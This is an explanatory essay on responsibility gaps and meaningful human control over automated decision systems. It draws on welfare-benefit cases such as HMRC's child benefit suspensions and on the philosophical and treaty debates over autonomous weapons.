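# Human-in-the-loop and meaningful human control as an answer to responsibility gaps

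## Kinds of responsibility and kinds of human involvement

Organisations now use automated systems to prepare many decisions about people, from loans to medical diagnoses. Often a person must approve what the system proposes before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The person is there partly to catch mistakes and partly to carry responsibility, since nobody can sensibly blame or fine a program. Philosophers have doubted whether the arrangement achieves the second purpose. They worry about responsibility gaps, where it seems fitting to hold someone responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. One proposed remedy is meaningful human control, the kind of control that is enough to make people responsible for what a system does.

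In an invented example, a benefits office has bought a system that compares claimants' records with other data and recommends which payments to suspend. Each recommendation appears on a clerk's screen, and the payment stops only if she clicks "approve". The system recommends suspending a payment to a family that is entitled to it. The clerk approves, the payment stops, and the family cannot pay its rent. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that built the system is the provider and the office that uses it is the deployer. Neither they nor the clerk wanted this outcome.

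Something similar happened in Britain in 2025. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used Home Office travel data to look for child benefit claimants who had moved abroad, and it suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border with Ireland appeared in the data never to have returned. According to the National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning.

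### What it means to be responsible

The question "Who is responsible for the family's unpaid rent?" has no single answer because "responsible" has several meanings. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses them to identify common sources of dispute. Five senses of the word matter for the benefits office.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, because causing something takes no understanding. The clerk's click, the system's output and whatever stray record lay behind that output all caused the payment to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person clearly played a part in causing it, but whether anyone should blame them is still an open question.

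Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to guard against a kind of harm, and people usually have it because of their role. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, mention a driver's duty to guard against collisions and a surgeon's duty to guard against harm during an operation. In the benefits office, the clerk has a duty to check a recommendation before she approves it, and her manager has a duty to give her the time and files to do so. Baum and colleagues adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for after a harm depends on what they had a duty to guard against before it. HMRC had left these duties vague. The National Audit Office found that it never appointed a single senior responsible owner for the scheme, and that operational staff removed the main check protecting eligible claimants without formally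 assessing the risk.

After the payment has stopped, the family can demand to know why, and whoever owes them that explanation is answerable. Answerability means being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify what happened. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, gives the example of a driver who has hit someone's parked car. The owner should not blame the driver straight away, but can insist on hearing how it happened. The driver may have a justification, such as having rightly swerved to avoid a small boy who ran into the road, or only an excuse, such as steering that failed in a conscientiously maintained car. In giving either reply, the driver accepts that the damage is theirs to explain, which they would not do by replying that someone else was driving.

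The same article holds that people are morally required to answer even for harm they cause by blameless accident. On that view, the clerk owes the family an account of the suspension even if she did her job perfectly. The philosopher David Shoemaker, as Baum and colleagues present his position, would disagree because he limits answerability to harms that reflect a person's own judgement.

To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame, which requires fault. The clerk is blameworthy if she had time to open the family's file and did not bother, but not if she read it carefully and the file was wrong. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* treats answerability as a presumption of blame, which a good enough justification or excuse defeats.

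Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without fault. The office may owe the family its arrears and compensation for distress even if nobody there did anything wrong. Penalties without fault are harder to defend than compensation without fault. In English law, a person who causes polluting matter to enter controlled waters commits an offence even if they could not reasonably have known it was happening. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* calls such convictions unjust because a conviction condemns. Compensation need not condemn anyone. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200, or about £63 each, under its existing redress policy, but those payments do not show whether any individual was at fault.

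An official who promises that "a human being is always responsible" could therefore be right about liability and quite wrong about blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action, in the sense that makes praise or blame fitting, only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these two conditions back at least to Aristotle. In an example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, a guest who breaks a valuable vase is not to blame if he lacked control because a running child knocked him into it, or if he lacked knowledge because someone had just put it behind the door he was opening. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, add that failing either condition excuses only people who are not at fault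 for their ignorance or inability.

Attributionists disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, they think it can be enough for blame that an action reflects a person's judgements, even if the person had no control over what they are blamed for. They would ask whether the clerk's quick click expressed indifference to the people on her list. But the argument about responsibility gaps depends on control and knowledge, and the clerk can have too little of both.

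The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. For John to be directly blameworthy, it seems he must be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong and what might follow; some philosophers add that he must believe he had an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he does not meet the first of these conditions. The clerk, by contrast, knows that she is clicking "approve" and that approval stops a payment. But she does not know that she is cutting off a family with a right to the money, which is what makes her act wrong.

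Even a diligent reviewer may lack the information needed to check a system's output. When the Dutch authorities' system flagged a childcare benefit claimant as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand but got no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). A reviewer in that position can look for signs of fraud but cannot test the grounds on which the system flagged the case.

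Even a well-informed expert may not know when to overrule an AI system. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that it is benign. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient later dies of the cancer. He had the X-ray, the training and the authority, but no way of telling that this was one of the cases the system gets wrong.

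A benefits clerk who can reject a system's recommendation may still lack meaningful control if she has too little time to review it or fears the consequences of overriding it. Poland's labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into groups, intending it as advice and leaving the final decision to job-centre staff. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the scheme, cites early statistics in which clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. That figure alone proves little, since clerks would also rarely overrule a system that was nearly always right. But the clerks rarely overrode the system mostly because they had no time to consider decisions in detail, and also because they feared repercussions from their supervisors.

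This does not excuse everyone. John may have thrown away the fitness centre's instruction booklet without reading it, in which case his ignorance is his own fault. He then bears derivative responsibility, which is responsibility for an outcome he could not control at the time, because of an earlier choice he could control. A clerk who skipped her training or a manager who cut the time for reading files might be in the same position.

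### In the loop, on the loop, before the loop

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a control loop, a path that runs from a sensor through a controller to an actuator and back. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces an early engineering diagram in which a person forms part of that path. In everyday English, being kept in the loop means being informed, as when a colleague copies you into emails, and it gives you no power. "Human in the loop" can have either meaning, so the phrase doesn't specify how much the person can do.

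Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the picture with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, which makes them a gate. A person is on the loop if the process runs to a decision by default but they can prevent or change it, a role Baum and Laux compare to a switch. On a well-known scale of automation, the difference is one small step, from a computer that carries out its suggestion if the human approves to one that gives the human a limited time to veto. The difference is large for the family, because if the clerk goes home sick, no payment stops when her role is in the loop, but every payment on the list stops when it is on the loop.

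A person can also have control over the rules, which means setting limits, thresholds, samples and conditions for escalation instead of deciding on single outputs. For example, the office's manager might forbid suspensions for households with a newborn, or require that certain cases go to a senior colleague. Baum and Laux count this as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, provided that the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the rules in response. They regard a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as ordinary design.

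HMRC's troubles show how much this position matters. In its pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, and dropped 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the wider rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. According to the National Audit Office, it judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had been suspended. The people who made that change did not decide any particular family's case, but they probably affected more families than any one caseworker did.

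A person's place in the process does not determine how well they oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it. A clerk who must approve every suspension but rubber-stamps them without forming a judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. In European law, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take it to require a human in the loop, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it, which seems right, though it depends heavily on the preparation. Gaube and colleagues warn that the worst combination is when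 an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

### When a suggestion decides

The automated system shows the clerk a suggestion that takes effect only if she accepts it, so formally she decides. Whether she actually decides depends on what would have led her to reject the suggestion. If she would have rejected it on finding the family's papers in order, the family's circumstances can still affect the result through her. If she would have approved any suggestion, the result depends on the system alone and her click only adds a delay.

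The EU's Court of Justice has recognised something similar in credit scoring. Baum and Laux note that, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, even when a lender has the formal power to say yes or no afterwards.

A suggestion can also bias the judgement meant to check it. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could have reached the same view by independent means. A clerk who reads the family's own letters can do so. If she sees only a summary that the system prepared, she is relying on the same system she has to check, so her agreement may be sincere without being independent.

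The clerk's approval therefore raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. What would she need to know and be able to do for approving a suggestion to count as controlling it? And when there are more suggestions than anyone can read, can human oversight still make somebody responsible for the ones that go wrong?

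## The argument that automation leaves no one responsible

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap for learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he compared them with ordinary machines. An ordinary machine comes with a manual describing what it will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results; if not, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted this behaviour.

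*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when there is no pilot.

Together, Matthias and Sparrow rely on four premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what it would do.
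2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning system can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. When the system does something seriously wrong, someone ought to be responsible.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that no one is responsible, and premise 4 distinguishes this gap from a misfortune such as a flood, for which no one is responsible either. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) adds the condition that there is a gap only if a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. The benefits office case meets that condition, because a human investigator who accused the family on the basis of one stray record would be responsible for the accusation.

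### Ruling out the programmer, the commander and the machine

Matthias supports premise 2 with a short history of programming. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find and fix every mistake. The builder of an expert system can still read and correct its rules, but no longer controls the order in which the system applies them. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its builder can only feed it test cases and watch the results. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error, and often has to keep learning while in use, so its builder must allow it to make errors. Matthias argues that at each stage the programmer has less control and the machine's environment has more influence.

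Sparrow then considers who could be put on trial. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts the risk. Or the weapon may have learned from experience to make choices the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

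Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders influence but do not determine what such a weapon does. He compares these weapons to child soldiers. Sending a child to kill a particular enemy might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the adult who gives the order still does not control the child, and the child is too young to bear responsibility.

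The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that being responsible means being a fitting target of punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer. A machine could be responsible only if its suffering moved us as a person's does, so that we would owe it compensation if we punished it by mistake. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war would put a person at risk, as sending a human soldier does.

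Sparrow's argument applies poorly to the benefits office. His objection to holding the commander responsible depends on the weapon having something like ends of its own, and a system that scores claimants' records has none. By his own reasoning, the managers who switched it on are more like the officer who fires the artillery. Matthias's argument fits better because it requires only that nobody could foresee or prevent the particular error.

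### Can practices of responsibility adapt?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology opens a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can include new technological entities. If he is right, premise 1 is too rigid, because it treats one set of conditions for being responsible as fixed. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard also outlines a workable notion of holding machines themselves responsible.

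Under a flexible practice, the benefits office might deal with the suspension without anyone needing to find an individual who foresaw it. After the family complained, the office would restore the payment and explain the error. The provider would have to correct the system, and a regulator could withdraw it if the errors continued.

Matthias could welcome all of that. He claims only that *traditional* ways of assigning responsibility fail, and he ends by calling for new ones in moral practice and in law. But he also thinks it is unjust to hold people responsible for things they could not control, and changing the practice does not remove that injustice. If the office adapts by blaming the clerk for an error she had no means of seeing, it treats her unfairly. Tigard's approach therefore seems promising for liability and answerability, but much less so for blameworthiness.

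Himmelreich mentions two other reasons for rejecting premise 1. Some philosophers accept moral luck, and so think that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Others trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, such as a manager's decision to buy the system without asking how often it is wrong. But tracing still requires control, at an earlier time, so it helps if somebody at that time could have known and done better.

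### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, and argues that commanders have it. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and the weapon works reliably. The commander controls whether the compound is hit. Now suppose the order is to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs a particular vehicle, since in a slightly different situation it would have picked another target or none. But the commander does control whether the region contains an armed machine that may bomb something. Himmelreich calls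 this a probabilistic outcome and thinks that controlling it is enough control for responsibility.

In his best example, which involves no computer, a killer has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Lang and colleagues report that the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci makes a similar argument about delegation. He argues that clinicians who let an AI system allocate scarce resources by a weighted lottery are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted dartboard.

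Himmelreich adds that commanders can hardly plead ignorance, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes mistake its target. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) published a similar argument that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was dangerously unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

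Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that figure is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This seems too quick, because the killer with the random machine also knew only a probability and was still responsible.

A more serious difficulty is that Himmelreich does not hold the commander responsible, strictly speaking, for the particular bombing. The commander must answer for taking the risk, and Himmelreich leaves open when the commander is also to blame. He describes a mountain rescue leader who knowingly sends rangers into danger to save an injured climber, and loses both the climber and a ranger. The leader has to justify that decision, but is to blame only if it was reckless or negligent. By the same reasoning, the office's managers must explain to the family why they run a system that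 sometimes stops the wrong payment. If they tested it carefully and the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody is to blame for the unpaid rent.

Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who could have chosen not to deploy the weapon. The managers had a similar choice but the clerk did not, so if she is responsible for the suspension, it must be for some other reason.

### Machines and corporations

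The philosopher Christian List starts from the fact that we already hold some non-human entities responsible. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that certain organised groups, such as companies, can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members. List (2021) extends the comparison to artificial intelligence, since companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and change the social world. List tentatively suggests that if a company can be a responsible moral agent, an AI system might be one too under certain conditions, which would make premise 3 false.

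Sparrow's test of punishment seems to rule out companies as well as machines, since neither can suffer. But a company is made up of people who can lose money or their jobs, and who can change how it behaves when that happens. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, conclude that corporations and AI agents differ in ways that make corporate responsibility the wrong model. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that public offices need anyone they hold accountable to be responsive to penalties. A civil servant has reason to be careful because she wants to keep her job and stay out of prison, but an automated benefits system has no comparable reason.

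List does not assume that today's AI systems can already bear responsibility. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his work, he would have regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. The comment objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

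List's work on groups is more relevant to the benefits office than his work on machines. The office is an organised body with procedures, a budget and a head, and it could be responsible for the suspension even if no member of its staff is. In that case the family could hold the office to account, though they would still have no individual to blame.

### What would be wrong with a gap?

Matthias himself describes a harm for which nobody is responsible and that troubles nobody very much. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Society accepts the loss. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges pessimists to explain why gaps involving AI should worry us more than this one.

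Sparrow argues that respect requires someone to accept responsibility for killing an enemy. If no one does, he says, we treat the enemy like vermin. He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and for what reasons. The stakes are lower in the benefits office, but a family that has lost its income to an error could reasonably complain if no one told them who was responsible and why, which they could not do if a sandstorm had caused the loss.

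Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also worry that if designers, managers and operators can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Both effects are plausible, but neither shows that blame is necessary. A law that makes the office pay for every wrongful suspension, whoever was at fault, would compensate the family and give the managers a reason to improve the system.

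Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller also make a more general case for tolerating gaps, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report it. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. They would accept the same of AI if it lowers the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes we know what reasonable care means for AI. Engineers know this for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about it for AI systems, whose behaviour depends on a chain of manufacturers, programmers and users.

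In *Responsibility Plus Gap Equals Problem*, Champagne replies to Königs that nobody can coherently admit that responsibility gaps exist and remain unmoved by them, just as a calamity must bother someone. He may be right about what the word "gap" implies, but Königs could instead call the wrongful suspension a harm for which no one is responsible and ask his question again. The better defence of premise 4 is that the family has a claim to an explanation, whether or not anyone is to blame.

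### Four gaps in one office

So far the critics have often been right about one kind of responsibility but not another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is typical of the debate. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, each with its own causes, and argue that Matthias and Sparrow recognized only one.

A culpability gap occurs when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In the benefits office, the clerk could not see why the system had flagged the family, the analyst had passed on a record supplied by another agency, and the developer had tested the software on the data available at the time. This can happen without machine learning. Political theorists have long written about the "problem of many hands" in large organisations, where so many people contribute to a result that none of them is clearly at fault. Machine learning makes the problem worse by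 adding a step that none of them can explain.

A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because it came from an opaque system. If the mother rings the office, the clerk can truthfully tell her that the computer recommended a suspension, but that does not explain why the clerk agreed.

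The office also has to explain itself to the public, through courts, auditors and parliament. If it cannot, it has a public accountability gap. Caseworkers used to exercise much of the discretion in welfare offices, and citizens could at least meet them. Digital systems have moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whose choices are hard for outsiders to inspect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) on American states where private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems used to allocate welfare benefits. When several agencies exchange data, a citizen may not know which one to ask for an explanation.

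The remaining gap, in active responsibility, exists before anything goes wrong. People may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, like a manager at the provider who believes that a convenient product is all she owes the public. Or they may know their duty but lack the training or the strength to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a soldier who knows the law of war but uses a new weapon illegally because of poor training or pressure from superiors. A clerk is in a similar position if she knows that she should read the file but her supervisor counts how many cases she closes.

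Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes this inevitable. They call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost an "ethics sink", and they trace it to decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it. Their account of bureaucracy, which draws on the sociologist Max Weber, also makes the clerk's excuse more defensible. Civil servants give up much of their discretion, and in return they carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This is acceptable because a chain of accountability runs from them up to elected officials, but not when the chain leads to a contractor whom no citizen can question.

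### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. They hold that some harms caused by machines are blameless, and that for the others, blame is appropriate but indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think we should worry instead about control gaps, which occur when a machine's makers have not kept its risk to a morally acceptable level.

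Suppose the benefits system makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 1% of them are wrong. On this view, the important question is whether it is acceptable to put 100 families a month at risk of losing money they are entitled to, given what it would take to reduce that number. If it is not, the office has a control gap, even in a month when no family suffers. Identifying who is to blame for one family's unpaid rent would not close that gap.

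This correction is helpful because people can measure and reduce a risk before any damage occurs, whereas they can look for culprits only afterwards. It also fits Himmelreich's view that managers answer for the risk they take. But it does not replace the other questions, because an office could reduce its errors to an acceptable level and still be unable to tell a family why its payment stopped. For a related reason, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and divides it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

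### Adding a person who can refuse

People who want a human in the loop usually accept that responsibility requires control and knowledge, that the machine cannot be responsible, and that someone should be. They deny premise 2, that no user can control what the system does in a particular case. They argue that the system only suggests, and that a person who can refuse the suggestion decides what happens to the family.

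By Himmelreich's definition, this gives the clerk a kind of control that his commander lacks. This family's payment stops if she clicks "approve" and continues if she does not, so she controls the particular outcome and not just a risk. Sparrow similarly concedes that requiring a human operator to approve each use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term.

But the clerk may have the power to refuse any suggestion without knowing which ones to refuse. To control whether the office cuts off entitled families, she has to refuse when the family is entitled and approve when it is not. Her decisions would then follow the families' circumstances, which is close to what theorists of meaningful human control call the tracking condition. If she cannot tell the cases apart, premise 2 is still true of the errors that matter, and adding her only gives the office someone to blame.

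Matthias dismissed having a human check the machine's results as a "trivial solution". His example was a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert were available to verify every result, he argued, nobody would need the machine. More generally, he thought people could not supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that works too fast and with too many variables for anyone to follow.

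He was too pessimistic about some kinds of work. Finding a suspicious record among millions is much harder than checking one a system has already flagged. The experienced staff in HMRC's pilot could remove wrong matches because they had payroll evidence that was missing from the travel data and knew how to interpret it.

Sparrow saw a different weakness, which he illustrates with a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar signals into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire but relies on the computer's classification, and if the icon is wrong, it is unclear that the pilot is responsible for the death. A clerk who reads only the system's summary of a family's file is in much the same position. Her power to refuse would restore responsibility only if she had evidence from outside the system, the skill and time to weigh it, and a supervisor who would not punish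 her for saying no.

Sparrow also expected armies to remove the human operator eventually, because the operator slows the weapon down and the reasons for building it are also reasons to let it act alone. Budgets can put similar pressure on public offices. If the benefits office bought its system to save staff time, every minute the clerk spends on a file reduces that saving.

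## What makes human control meaningful

Critics of autonomous weapons noticed that soldiers who approve targets, like the clerk, can have the power to refuse in name only, and began to ask for "meaningful" human control. They meant the adjective to exclude such nominal control, but for several years nobody explained in detail what real control would require.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

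The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, in a paper on the UK government's policy on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The group asked for such control over individual attacks. In a 2015 primer, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that the people using a weapon must decide consciously, rather than push a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, and must know enough about the weapon, the target and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful. Users must also be properly trained, and the weapon must be designed and tested for effective control.

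States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". By September 2026, more than 70 states considered the group's work a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

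At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding protocol. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters, but the legal news service Jurist describes that figure as including states that were merely open to negotiating. The United States and Russia opposed a binding mandate. Jurist reports that the US preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

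Since either Russia or the United States could block a decision, the conference adopted a weaker mandate. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of drafting from the viewpoint of an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

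The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but still wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the coming talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Supporters of rules that require meaningful control will have to explain what it is.

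### Acting for reasons of one's own

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential explanation of what makes human control meaningful. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of "guidance control", the kind of control over an action that makes a person responsible for it. Their theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for what they do even if all their actions have ordinary causes. This suits an account of control over machines, because if responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing any part of a decision to a machine might remove that responsibility.

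Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons: in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Severe agoraphobia can prevent someone from acting on a reason she recognises. She may see a stranger in the street whom she could easily rescue, and know that she ought to go out, but be unable to open the door. Responsiveness depends on what the process would do if the reasons were different, just as a glass is fragile because of what would happen if it fell, even if it never does.

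Second, the process must be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond skilfully to reasons that are somebody else's. To make a process her own, a person must believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin meets this requirement, so she cannot shift responsibility for the result to the coin toss.

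Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of what happens inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include the tools and other people through which someone acts. In the benefits office, the process consists of the software, the clerk and the procedures, and the two requirements apply to the whole process. Examining the software or the clerk alone therefore cannot show that the system is under control.

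### The tracking condition

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. The word comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- if it were false, she would not believe it; and
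- if it were true, she would believe it.

Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and go to make coffee. It starts to rain, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer win match point, and turn off the television. Later the real match resumes and he wins that too. Your belief that he is champion is true and you have good grounds for it, but you don't know that he won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

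A machine can also be right by accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies very well. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier relied on the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. High accuracy on familiar cases therefore does not establish that a system is tracking the right thing.

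A system under meaningful control has to represent the facts that matter and do what the relevant people have reason to want, given those facts. It need not be infallible. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reliability it needs depends on the setting, so a robot caring for patients should respond to signs of distress more readily than a robot working in a shop. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

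The reasons can belong to someone other than the person operating the machine. An automated car should obey the speed limit even if its driver is in a hurry, and it is then following the lawmakers' reasons. The reasons can also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. They regard the weapon as under her control because it does what she wants, and she is plainly guilty of the unlawful attack. On their account, meaningful control helps to make somebody responsible for an outcome, even a terrible one.

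### The tracing condition

The requirement that the process be one's own becomes the tracing condition. Philosophers already speak of tracing in cases of derivative responsibility, such as a drunk driver's responsibility for an accident. That case involves only one person and no intelligent machine. If an aircraft's collision-avoidance system prevents the pilot from doing what he should, he may be responsible because he failed to check it before take-off. But he also depends on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and the responsibility may trace back to one of them instead.

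For a system to meet the condition, at least one person involved in designing or using it must:

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects.

One person must meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will decide responsibly when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they have had little training and overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, and together they have all the necessary understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still conclude that there is a responsibility gap, because nobody both knows what could go wrong and regards it as their own concern.

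These two requirements go further than keeping records so that investigators can find a culprit, because a person who meets both has the knowledge and the motive to prevent the harm. They also give designers a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

### Control without a person in the loop

Putting a person in the loop is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre's button example shows why it is not sufficient. The soldier who presses the button whenever the light comes on is in the loop, since the weapon does not fire without him. But he would press it whether the target was a tank or a school bus, so his presence does nothing to make the weapon respond to the difference.

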